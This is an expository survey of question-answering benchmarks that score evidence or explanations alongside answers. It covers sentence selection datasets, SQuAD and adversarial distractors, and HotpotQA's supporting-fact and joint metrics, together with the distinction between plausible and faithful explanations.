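# Question-answering benchmarks that score explanations: from single-sentence selection to multi-hop and abstractive reasoning

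## What it means to score an answer by its evidence

In question answering, a computer system answers a question in ordinary language, often using a passage or collection of documents it is given. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. Most benchmarks score only the answer, but a smaller group also requires the system to return its evidence or some other explanation. These benchmarks usually score the explanation by comparing it with gold evidence, meaning the sentences, facts or text that human annotators marked as the correct support for the answer.

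Benchmarks score explanations as well as answers because a correct answer shows little about how a system found it. If a question starts with "who", a system can pick any person's name in the document and be right fairly often. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the correct answer without the intended reasoning. Shortcuts that rely on shared words or the expected type of answer are called surface matching. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019) gave such shortcuts as their reason for scoring explanations in *R4C*.

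Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas (2020), in *A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension*, call a benchmark explanation-supporting if it includes gold explanations that developers can use as an additional training signal, or if its design lets researchers measure explanations quantitatively or test explanatory inference. They list seventeen datasets from 2015 to 2020, which are varied because each had to meet at least one of these conditions, not both. In some, the answer is itself an explanation, because the system reads a set of observations and picks the hypothesis that best accounts for them. In others, the annotations were not meant as explanations. For example, *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) notes that the sentence labels in MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, were originally a check that each question needed several sentences.

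### Extractive and abstractive reasoning

How much an explanation has to contain depends on the question, as Thayaparan and colleagues show with two examples. One question asks for the birth date of the father of the wrestler Erik Watts. Two sentences are enough to answer it, one describing Erik Watts as the son of Bill Watts and the other giving Bill Watts's birth date, May 5, 1939. Bill Watts, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity that links the two sentences. Each sentence supports one hop, or step of inference, so this is a multi-hop question. A reader can tell from the question's wording that the steps are to find the father and then his birth date. The reader then has to find those facts in the text and recognize that "Bill Watts" and "William F. Watts Jr." are the same man. Reasoning is extractive when, as here, a reader can take the steps from the question and complete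 them from the given text.

The other question is "What is an example of a force producing heat?", and the correct answer is "Two sticks getting warm when rubbed together". The question's wording doesn't show which reasoning steps to take. The explanation combines five general facts: sticks are objects; rubbing things together moves them against each other; friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other; friction is a force; and friction raises an object's temperature. Friction links the question to the answer, but the word appears in neither. Abstractive reasoning like this needs general knowledge, such as a definition or a law of nature, that neither the question nor the passage states.

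The border is not sharp. Even the wrestling question requires the general knowledge that if Erik is Bill's son, then Bill is Erik's father, but nobody writes that down.

The literature also uses "abstractive" for an explanation written in new words rather than copied from the input. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) use the word this way in *WT5?!*, where they train a text-generating model to add an explanation after its answer. A task can have either property without the other. Inoue and colleagues had annotators explain questions much like the one about the wrestler, and let them use phrases such as "is lead singer of" that need not occur in the articles, so the wording is new but the reasoning is extractive. MultiRC is the reverse, because its questions can call for commonsense, causal or mathematical inference, but its gold evidence consists of sentences from the passage, which leaves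 the general knowledge unstated.

Some tasks require both abstractive reasoning and an explanation in new words. Narang and colleagues give the sentence "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence". Readers take "they" to mean the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters. That reason is not in the sentence, so no span copied from it could express it. It is simplest to call the reasoning "abstractive" and an explanation in new words "free-text".

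"Extractive" also names an answer format in which the system copies its answer from the text. In *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) warn against inferring the type of reasoning from that label, since datasets with the same format can contain very different problems.

### Forms of explanation

The same answer can have explanations of several forms. For Bill Watts's birth date they would look roughly like this:

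| Form | Explanation of "May 5, 1939" |
| --- | --- |
| One sentence | The sentence that gives Bill Watts's birth date |
| Set of sentences | That sentence, plus the one that describes Erik Watts as his son |
| Graph of facts | Erik Watts → is the son of → Bill Watts; Bill Watts → has the birth date → May 5, 1939 |
| Decomposition of the question | 1. Return the father of Erik Watts. 2. Return the birth date of #1. |
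| Free text | "Erik's father is Bill Watts, whose birth date is May 5, 1939." |

The single sentence contains the answer but doesn't show why Bill Watts is the right man. A set of sentences can show this, and *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) uses such sets for its multi-hop questions over Wikipedia, calling each sentence a supporting fact. Whole sentences are still coarse, because a system earns full credit for a sentence even when only half of it matters. Inoue and colleagues therefore split the explanation into small steps, each made of two entities and the relation between them. *WorldTree* (Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2018) keeps whole sentences about elementary science but links those that share words into a graph.

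A decomposition breaks a question into simpler ones and contains no facts. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020) observe in *BREAK It Down* that people can write one without knowing the answer or where to look for it. A system can also produce a flawless decomposition and still get the answer wrong. In the table, "#1" stands for whatever the earlier step returned. Thayaparan and colleagues call a decomposition an operational explanation, as opposed to a knowledge-based explanation, which lays out the facts that connect question and answer.

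Free-text explanations can express the most, since they can include information that the input lacks, but their quality is harder to control and their correctness is harder to score. Language models have since begun to use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) studies this as a third form of explanation, alongside highlighted input and free text.

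### Scoring a set of sentences

When the evidence is a set of sentences, scoring it means counting. One example question from Yang and colleagues asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The answer is Malfunkshun. The two source paragraphs contain eight numbered sentences, and the gold evidence is sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Suppose a system returns sentences 1, 2, 7 and 8.

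- Precision is the share of returned sentences that are gold: 3 out of 4, or 0.75.
- Recall is the share of gold sentences that the system returned: 3 out of 5, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.
- Exact match is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.

A system that returned all eight sentences would do better than this one, with a recall of 1, a precision of 5/8 and an F1 of 0.77. Adding distractors, which look relevant but do not support the answer, makes that tactic ineffective. If eight distractor paragraphs brought the total to 40 sentences, returning everything would yield an F1 of only 0.22.

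Exact match is especially strict when the evidence is a span of words, because a boundary that is off by one word counts as a complete miss. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) thought it probably too harsh for scoring spans in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with human-marked evidence. They accept a predicted span if the words it shares with a gold span make up more than half of all the words the two cover together.

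Scoring has to be even more tolerant when annotators write explanations in their own words. Inoue and colleagues collected three reference explanations per question and score a system's explanation against the one it matches best. Scored this way, explanations by qualified human annotators averaged an F1 of 69.0 out of 100 with one reference and 75.6 with three. Even with three references, then, they lost about a quarter of the possible score, mostly, it seems, because they had phrased the same relation differently.

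### Sufficiency and necessity

Evidence is sufficient if a reader can reach the answer from it alone. A piece of evidence is necessary if the reader can no longer reach the answer once it is removed. Overlap with gold evidence is not a reliable measure of either property, as the Mother Love Bone question shows. Sentences 1, 2 and 7 are arguably sufficient, because together they name Malfunkshun, identify Andrew Wood as its singer and a later member of Mother Love Bone, and place his death days before the planned release of *Apple*. Sentence 4 adds little except where and when Mother Love Bone formed. Yet a system that returned only sentences 1, 2 and 7 would get an F1 of 0.75, while one that returned 2, 4, 6 and 7 would get 0.89, despite omitting the only sentence that names Malfunkshun.

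Redundant text causes a different problem. If a film review contains the word "great" twice, either occurrence is sufficient to show that the review is positive, so neither is necessary. Researchers call evidence comprehensive when it includes everything that supports the answer, which here means both occurrences. Wiegreffe and Marasović hold that highlighted evidence must be sufficient to be valid but need not be comprehensive, and they find that instructions to annotators typically don't require comprehensiveness. A system that marks both occurrences then loses precision when it is scored against an annotator who marked only one.

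Evidence can also be necessary without being sufficient. Rogers and colleagues describe datasets in which the reader must combine the passage with world knowledge that it leaves out. How much an explanation may leave out depends on who reads it. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, the feature that would best help a tree survive a forest fire is thick bark. A teacher may only need to be told that bark is a protective covering, but a five-year-old also needs to be told that fire harms living things and that a tree is a living thing. By that standard, the five facts about the warm sticks are slightly incomplete, because none of them connects a rise in temperature with heat.

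### Plausibility and faithfulness

Evidence that convinces a reader may have nothing to do with how the system got its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should always distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing or correct an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's answer.

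Scoring against gold evidence can rank an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one, as two imaginary systems answering the wrestling question show. The first answers from parametric knowledge, having learned Bill Watts's birth date in training. A separate component then lists the two gold sentences, which get an F1 of 1 even though the system didn't use them to answer. The second system takes a shortcut by picking the only date in the passage, and returns only the sentence that contains it. That evidence accurately reflects what the system did but gets an F1 of 0.67.

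In the baseline model of Yang and colleagues, a classifier labels each sentence as supporting or not, while other layers of the same network search the text for the answer. Those layers can take the answer from any sentence, including one that the classifier labels as not supporting.

Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons why human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to how a model reached its answer. First, people would not need an explanation if they already understood the model. Second, gold labels record what a model ought to do, whereas a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. When a model answers wrongly, the gold evidence for the right answer is unlikely to describe how the model reached its own.

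Evidence that people work better with a model's explanations does not prove that the explanations reflect how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights would not show which words influenced the model's answer.

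One response is to build faithfulness into the model's design. DeYoung and colleagues describe designs in which one component extracts a few snippets and a second sees only those snippets when it predicts the answer. This rules out the rest of the text as a source, but it does not show how the second component used the snippets. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that anyone who calls a design inherently interpretable still has to test the claim. A large language model could also ignore the evidence even when it receives exactly the right sentences. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that such models may disregard the input and rely on internal knowledge, and will produce answers even when the input lacks the information needed to determine them.

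Agreement with gold evidence therefore measures plausibility at most, and does so imperfectly, because people support the same answer in different ways. In Yang and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers. Wiegreffe and Marasović, like Herrewijnen and colleagues, object that when a dataset has only one reference explanation, a system can lose marks for an equally good alternative.

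Faithfulness is even harder to measure, because nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning to compare it with the explanation. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the evidence to see whether the answer changes. Among the kinds of highlighted evidence Sun compared, pairs of related phrases did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one such deletion test. Sun also found that training a model to do better on one faithfulness test for chain-of-thought reasoning did not consistently improve its results on others, which suggests that the tests measure different things. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged the field to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

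## Picking the one sentence that holds the answer, 2007 to 2020

The simplest form of gold evidence is a single sentence. In answer sentence selection, a system ranks candidate sentences by how likely each is to answer a given question. The top sentence is both the answer and the evidence for it. *What is the Jeopardy Model?* (Wang, Smith and Mitamura, 2007) introduced what became the standard dataset for this task.

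They drew on the question-answering competition of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where a system returned a short answer, such as a year, and named a document that supported it. A system could get full credit even if it took the answer from an irrelevant sentence. For the question "When did James Dean die?", one document has a sentence reporting his death in a car collision in 1955 and another mentioning 1955 as the year a studio hired an adviser for one of his films. A system that took "1955" from the second sentence still got full credit because it had named the right document. Scoring sentences instead of documents prevents this.

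To build the dataset, now known as TREC-QA, Wang and colleagues started from the documents that competing teams had returned for each question. A program selected the sentences that shared at least one word with the question, not counting common words such as "the" or "of". People then judged whether each sentence answered the question. On average, a test question had 3.6 correct candidate sentences and 20 incorrect ones.

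### Aligning the question with the answer

A sentence can share many words with a question without answering it. For the question "Who is the leader of France?", a sentence about Henri Hadjenberg, "the leader of France's Jewish community", contains every keyword in the right order but is wrong. A correct candidate is "Bush later met with French President Jacques Chirac", which contains neither "leader" nor "France".

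Wang and colleagues tried to tell such sentences apart by their syntax. Their model works on dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. It treats the question as a loose rewording of the answer sentence and estimates how probable that rewording is. Each question word aligns with one word of the candidate, and an alignment scores well if

- the two words are of the same kind, such as two nouns or two place names;
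- they are identical or related in meaning, according to the lexical database WordNet;
- words that are linked in the question align with words that are linked in the candidate.

In the question, "leader" is linked directly to "France", as "President" is to "French" in the Chirac sentence. In the Hadjenberg sentence, "leader" is linked to "France" only through "community".

Nobody tells the model which alignment is right, so it adds up the probabilities of all of them. Leaving out the notation for the trees, the score of a candidate *a* for a question *q* is

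score(*a*) = p(*q* | *a*) = Σₓ p(*q*, *x* | *a*),

where *x* runs over the possible alignments. If all candidates are equally likely to begin with, ranking them by this score is the same as ranking them by p(*a* | *q*), the probability that *a* is the answer.

### Scoring a ranking

Two measures became standard for these rankings. Suppose a system ranks five candidates and the correct ones come second and fifth.

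- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence: 1/2, or 0.50.
- The average precision takes the precision at each rank where a correct sentence appears, and averages these values over all the correct sentences: (1/2 + 2/5) / 2, or 0.45.

Averaging each score over all questions gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and the mean average precision (MAP). Only average precision counts correct sentences after the first. If the correct sentence in fifth place moved up to third, the reciprocal rank would stay at 0.50, but the average precision would rise to (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.58.

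The 2007 model reached a MAP of 0.603 and an MRR of 0.685, compared with 0.435 and 0.557 for the better of two earlier methods that Wang and colleagues reimplemented. Most of the gain came from using word meanings from WordNet, without which the model's MAP was 0.483.

### How TREC-QA favored word matching

Six years later, in *Question Answering Using Enhanced Lexical Semantic Models*, Yih, Chang and colleagues (2013) tried much simpler methods on the same test questions. Ranking the candidates at random gave a MAP of 0.397. Counting the content words that a candidate shared with the question gave 0.571, and giving rarer words more weight raised this to 0.598, almost the same as the 2007 model. Three later systems that also relied on syntax had scored between 0.595 and 0.631. Yih and colleagues reached 0.709 without parsing, by using richer resources on which words are related in meaning.

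TREC-QA's selection rule helps explain why counting words did so well. It leaves out sentences that share no content word with the question, including correct answers that a word counter would rank last. Yang, Yih and Meek (2015), in *WIKIQA*, give the example "How did Seminole war end?", which the sentence "Ultimately, the Spanish Crown ceded the colony to United States rule" answers. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude the Chirac sentence, the kind of case that the syntactic model was meant to handle. The rule makes the task harder in one respect, since every incorrect candidate also shares a word with the question.

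### WikiQA and questions without an answer

Yang, Yih and Meek changed both the questions and the candidate sentences. They took 3,047 questions that people had typed into Bing in 2010 and 2011 before clicking on a Wikipedia page. The candidates were all the sentences in that page's opening summary, whatever words they contained. Three crowd workers per question judged whether the summary answered it and, if so, marked the sentences that did. Of the 29,258 candidates, 1,473 were correct, and about a fifth of the correct ones shared no content word with the question.

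Yang, Yih and Meek ran the same methods on both datasets, using only the WikiQA questions that had a correct sentence:

| Method | TREC-QA MAP | TREC-QA MRR | WikiQA MAP | WikiQA MRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word count | 0.592 | 0.666 | 0.489 | 0.492 |
| Weighted word count | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.510 | 0.513 |
| Word-meaning model of Yih and colleagues | 0.695 | 0.762 | 0.599 | 0.609 |
| Neural network | 0.559 | 0.623 | 0.619 | 0.628 |
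| Neural network plus word counts | 0.695 | 0.763 | 0.652 | 0.665 |

The neural network, which compares representations of whole sentences, scored lower than plain word counting on TREC-QA but 0.13 MAP higher on WikiQA. Yang, Yih and Meek concluded that WikiQA requires understanding more than the meanings of single words. That is plausible, but the amount of training data may also have contributed, since WikiQA had 2,118 training questions to TREC-QA's 94 and neural networks tend to benefit from more data. Adding word counts still improved the network's results on WikiQA, so words shared by the question and the candidate sentence remained a useful clue.

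WikiQA also keeps questions that have no correct candidate, which TREC-QA had discarded. There are 1,805 of them, more than half of the total. They allow a task called answer triggering, in which a system must return a sentence only if one of the candidates answers the question. MAP and MRR cannot score this task, because both assume that there is a correct sentence to rank. Yang, Yih and Meek instead had the system return its top candidate only when the score passed a threshold, and computed precision, recall and F1 over questions. The best F1 was 32.2 out of 100, with a precision of 28.0, meaning that nearly three quarters of the sentences the system returned were wrong.

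Few researchers have access to search logs. For *SelQA*, Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi (2016) instead paid crowd workers to write questions about sections of Wikipedia articles, and collected 7,904 for about $770. People who write a question with the text in front of them tend to reuse its words, so the researchers also had workers paraphrase the questions. This cut the share of a question's words that also occurred in its answer from about 45% to 38%. The best model's MRR was 0.899 on the original questions and 0.852 on the paraphrases. The effect was larger in answer triggering, where the model with the best overall F1 found the right sentence for 55% of the answerable original questions but only 39% of the paraphrased ones.

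### Near-perfect scores from pretrained models

Scores rose sharply once researchers could start from large language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Garg, Vu and Moschitti (2019), in *TANDA*, trained such models further in two steps. They first trained them on answer sentence selection in general, using 57,242 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries with answers marked in Wikipedia. They then adapted them to the target dataset. Their best model raised the record MAP from 0.834 to 0.920 on WikiQA and from 0.875 to 0.943 on TREC-QA. Di Liello (2023), in *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers*, reported new records on both after adding training tasks such as recognizing whether two pieces of text came from the same paragraph. Di Liello also noted that research was by then shifting toward models that write their own answers.

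These numbers make the models look somewhat better than they are. The TREC-QA test set that Garg and colleagues used has only 68 questions, so a single question can move the average by 1.5 points. Part of the rise since 2007 comes from a change in scoring. According to Yih and colleagues, the older evaluation script marked 4 of 72 questions wrong whatever a system returned, which capped the MAP at 0.944. Without those four questions, the 2007 model's 0.603 would be about 0.64.

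Garg and colleagues tested only on questions with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, so their models never had to decide whether any candidate was correct (answer triggering). They also tried their method on three sets of questions for the voice assistant Alexa, with up to 100 candidates per question from a search engine. On these sets, the best model's MAP was between 0.514 and 0.680, and its top sentence was correct for 58% to 75% of the questions. Lower-quality training labels probably explain some of the gap, but picking from a hundred web sentences is also harder than picking from the ten or so in a Wikipedia summary.

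Models of this kind score each candidate independently. This suits questions that one sentence can answer, and it later gave researchers a way to test whether multi-hop questions needed more than one.

### SQuAD as a single-sentence task

Most attention had meanwhile moved to a format that seems more demanding, in which the system has to return the exact words of the answer. SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, uses this format and contains more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. A system's score is the overlap between the words it returns and the reference answer.

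One sentence was usually enough. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) examined 50 random questions and found 49 answerable from the paragraph, 92% of them from a single sentence. A typical question, "Where did Tesla return to in 1873?", is answered by the paragraph's opening statement that Tesla returned to his birthplace, Smiljan, in 1873. The crowd workers did not have to combine sentences, and the easiest way to write a question with a short answer is to rephrase one statement as a question. One strong model scored slightly higher when Min and colleagues gave it only the sentence that contained the answer (85.1 F1) than when they gave it the full paragraph (83.1 F1).

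SQuAD's span format contained an implicit sentence-selection task, which surface matching could mostly solve with little understanding. Ranking sentences by the words and short phrases they shared with the question, with more weight for rarer ones, put the right sentence first 81.2% of the time. Guessing would succeed about 20% of the time, since a SQuAD paragraph has about five sentences.

### Adding a misleading sentence

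Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether models relied on such matching by adding one distractor sentence to the end of each paragraph. They made each distractor in four steps:

1. Change the meaning of the question by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their opposites. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
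2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer.

Jia and Liang's method produced up to five distractor sentences per question, and the main test added whichever one lowered the model's score most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In four models they analyzed more closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. Models did best on the altered paragraphs when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph word for word, which suggests that they chose whichever sentence best matched the question.

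People were much harder to fool than the models. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on the same test, but that test takes the worst of several tries, so it also counts ordinary slips against them. In a fairer comparison, with one randomly chosen distractor per question, people lost 3.4 points and the sixteen models lost about 29.

Training on distractors helped less than it first seemed. One model's F1 on the main test rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after Jia and Liang added automatically generated distractors to its training data. When they put the distractors at the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a handful of familiar fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes follow-ups including AddSent-Diverse, which varied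 the added sentences to keep models from learning such patterns, and SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions, much as WikiQA had done.

### Hiding the question or the passage

A model could also take a cruder shortcut by ignoring part of its input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked for this by training models on data in which either the question or the passage had been made uninformative. The passage-only version paired each passage with a random question, and the question-only version replaced the passage with gibberish that had possible answers scattered through it.

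SQuAD did well, with a leading model scoring an F1 of 79.1 on the intact data, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Other datasets did worse. On 14 of the 20 artificial reasoning tasks in bAbI, a model that never saw the real question was right more than half the time. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next, and the last of those 20 sentences was often about as useful alone as all of them together.

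Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD unusually carefully designed, which is compatible with Jia and Liang's results. Matching a question's words against a passage requires both the question and the passage, so a dataset can pass Kaushik and Lipton's tests and still reward a model for little more than matching.

The same applies to high scores in sentence selection. TANDA's results cannot come from counting shared words, since that yields a MAP of only about 0.5 on WikiQA. They show that a model can usually find the supporting sentence in a short list that contains one, a useful skill similar to the one later needed to score the citations in a language model's answer. But in a short list, a sentence on the right topic that contains a name or date of the right type will often be correct, and neither WikiQA nor TREC-QA includes distractors written to break that pattern. Jia and Liang tested older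 models on a different task, so those models' failures do not prove that TANDA would fail in the same way, but a high MAP does not rule it out.

### Why the chosen sentence answers the question

A selected sentence also leaves the reader to work out how it answers the question. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, tried to make that connection explicit. Take the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" and a Wikipedia passage about the film. A QED explanation has three parts:

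1. The sentence that contains the answer, here one describing the film as "written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki".
2. The phrases in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing: "the film howl's moving castle" and "Howl's Moving Castle".
3. The inference that remains once those phrases are set aside: if someone wrote and directed X, that person wrote X.

The second part is harder than it looks. In a sample of 100 such pairs, only 12% were identical strings, because passages often use a pronoun or a description such as "the winner". The third part rules out a sentence like the one about Henri Hadjenberg, since leading a community in France is not the same as leading France.

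Lamm and colleagues annotated about 9,000 examples from Natural Questions. Among those with a valid short answer, 77% fitted the scheme, and the others typically needed more than one sentence. Given the correct answer, a trained model matched the phrases with an F1 of 64.6, while human annotators agreed with each other at 84.1. These scores cover only the phrase matching. The inference is what remains after it, so nobody scored whether a model could tell a valid inference from an invalid one.

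To find out whether such explanations help people, they showed 354 raters answers from a question-answering system, half of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. Every rater saw the question, the passage and the highlighted answer, and two of the three groups saw further highlighting:

| Highlighted text | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 90.4% | 44.3% |
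| Answer and its sentence | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| Answer, its sentence and the matching phrases | 90.6% | 49.7% |

The full explanation helped raters catch more wrong answers, though they still missed half. Some of the gain may come from general suspicion, because raters who saw more highlighting accepted fewer answers overall. After adjusting for differences between raters and between questions, Lamm and colleagues found that the full explanation made raters significantly better at catching wrong answers but significantly worse at recognizing correct ones.

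The study did not measure faithfulness. Lamm and colleagues wrote the explanations by hand and told raters that the system had used the highlighted information to find its answer. Their own model, which produces both an answer and an explanation, answered slightly better after training on QED data (74.5% against 73.4%), but its design does not make the answer depend on the explanation. They say its explanations have no causal guarantee and leave open how to measure faithfulness.

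## HotpotQA and the leaderboard for supporting facts, 2018

One sentence is enough to answer most SQuAD questions. WikiHop and MultiRC, two datasets released shortly before HotpotQA, contain questions meant to require more than one sentence, but neither scores a system's evidence.

*Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) introduced WikiHop, a dataset built from Wikidata, which is a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Each fact has three parts, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India), and leaving out the last part turns it into a question. To find documents, a program started at the article about the gardens and followed links to other articles, collecting those that led to a possible answer. One path leads through the article on Mumbai to India. Another leads through the article on the Arabian Sea to Pakistan,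 Iran and Somalia, which become wrong answer options. The program dropped any question whose answer the first article stated.

This method produced 51,318 questions, but nobody marked which sentences supported the answers, and for some questions no sentence did. Crowd workers who checked a sample judged that in 26% of cases the answer did not follow from the articles on its path. In 44% of the cases where the answer did follow or was likely, one article was enough. For instance, an article that describes Witold Cichy as a Polish footballer reveals his citizenship, so the reader doesn't need the article about his birthplace.

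The method also created a shortcut. If the article on London was among the documents, the answer was usually the United Kingdom, whatever the question. Choosing answers by such associations alone gave an accuracy of 74.6%, and Welbl and colleagues had to discard more than 90% of the training questions to reduce this to 36.7%. On the filtered data, the better of two neural models reached 42.9%, while a human annotator answered 74% of a sample correctly. The model's accuracy rose to 57.9% when it received only the articles on the correct path, so finding the relevant text was a large part of its difficulty.

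To build MultiRC, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (*Looking Beyond the Surface*, 2018) had people write questions about a single passage and list the sentences needed to answer each one, 2.4 on average. Other workers then saw each question with only one of those sentences at a time, and the question failed the check if a majority thought any one sentence was enough. Only 5,825 of 9,872 questions qualified as needing several sentences. The check was worthwhile, because about half of the supposedly multi-sentence questions the researchers sampled from an older dataset, MCTest, failed it.

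MultiRC scores only the answer options, several of which can be correct, so a system can get full marks without identifying any evidence. A simple model based mainly on shared words reached an F1 of 63.5 on the test set, compared with 47.6 for coin tosses and 81.8 for people.

### Building HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues combined features of both datasets. Their questions draw on two Wikipedia articles, as WikiHop's often do, but people wrote them and marked the evidence. In pilot studies, workers who received arbitrary sets of paragraphs had trouble thinking of a meaningful multi-hop question, so the researchers chose the pairs with care:

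1. A program extracted the links in the first paragraph of every English Wikipedia article, since a link often reflects a relation that a question could use.
2. For bridge questions, it picked two linked articles. To answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader has to get from the band to Thom Yorke, the bridge entity, and then to his birthday. The researchers selected suitable bridge entities by hand. They avoided countries, which many otherwise unrelated articles link to, and highly technical subjects.
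3. For comparison questions, it picked two articles from one of 42 lists of similar entities. An example is "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?"
4. A crowd worker read the first paragraphs of both articles, wrote a question that required both, and gave the answer.
5. The worker marked the sentences needed to reach the answer, which became the supporting facts.

About three quarters of the pairs were for bridge questions. Some comparison questions have a yes/no answer, which makes them harder to answer from one article. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone, but "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

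The workers produced 112,779 valid examples, and Yang and colleagues then removed the easy ones from the pool for testing. They first sampled questions from the most productive workers, who had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions to the training set, which removed 18,089 examples from the pool. They then split the remaining examples into thirds and had a baseline model answer each third after training on the other two. The model answered 60% of the examples correctly and with high confidence, and they moved these 56,814 to the training set as well. The development set and the two test sets, with 7,405 questions each, came from what was left.

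This second filter selected questions that were hard for one 2018 model, but those questions did not necessarily need more hops. The researchers estimated that 93.3% of the examples the model answered confidently were multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of the development set. Of 100 development and test questions that they sorted by hand, 42 required finding a bridge entity first and 27 compared two entities. Another 15 asked for something with several properties, such as the former Pittsburgh Pirates player nicknamed "The Cobra". Six needed only one paragraph. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) notes that others later found ways to answer HotpotQA questions without multi-hop reasoning.

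HotpotQA has two settings, each with its own test set. In the distractor setting, a system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the gold paragraphs that the worker saw, and the other eight are distractors that a search program found by matching words and word pairs from the question. In the full-wiki setting, the system must find its evidence among the first paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles.

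### The joint score

HotpotQA scores answers by word overlap, as SQuAD does, and evidence by sentence overlap. It also has a joint score that combines the two:

joint precision = answer precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × evidence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

One question asks about the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died, and it has five supporting facts. If a system correctly answers "Malfunkshun" and marks three sentences, two of them gold, its answer precision and recall are both 1, its evidence precision is 2/3 and its evidence recall is 2/5. The joint F1 is 2 × 2/3 × 2/5 / (2/3 + 2/5), or 0.5. Joint exact match is 0 because it requires a perfect answer and a perfect set of sentences. If the answer shares no word with the reference, the joint F1 is 0 however good the evidence is.

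Joint F1 equals the evidence F1 when the answer is fully correct, and becomes a distinct measure only when the answer is partly right. If the same system had answered "band Malfunkshun", its answer precision would be 1/2 and its joint F1 about 0.36. Multiplying the answer F1 by the evidence F1 would give 0.33. *Compiled Memory* (2026) defines joint F1 as this product, so its joint scores are not strictly comparable with the official ones.

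### The baseline and the crowd workers

Yang and colleagues adapted a strong model from the SQuAD era as their baseline. To estimate human performance, they had at least three more workers answer 1,000 of the questions and mark the evidence. They then scored the original worker against whichever of the new responses matched best. They also ran the baseline on this sample, both with distractors and with only the two gold paragraphs:

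| System and test | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, full-wiki test set | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 |
| Baseline, distractor test set | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| Baseline, human sample with distractors | 68.99 | 74.67 | 52.37 |
| Baseline, human sample with gold paragraphs only | 74.67 | 90.41 | 68.15 |
| Original crowd worker, human sample | 91.40 | 90.04 | 82.55 |

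The original worker had seen only the two gold paragraphs, so the last two rows are the fairest comparison. The model picked supporting facts as well as the worker did, but its answers scored almost 17 points lower. Once a model has the right paragraphs, choosing the sentences an annotator would mark evidently takes less understanding than answering the question.

The full-wiki setting was hard mainly because of the search. On the development set, the baseline's answer F1 on bridge questions fell from 59.09 with distractors to 30.42 in the full-wiki setting, but on comparison questions it fell only from 55.05 to 50.70. A comparison question usually names both entities, so a search program can look for them directly, while a bridge question leaves one out.

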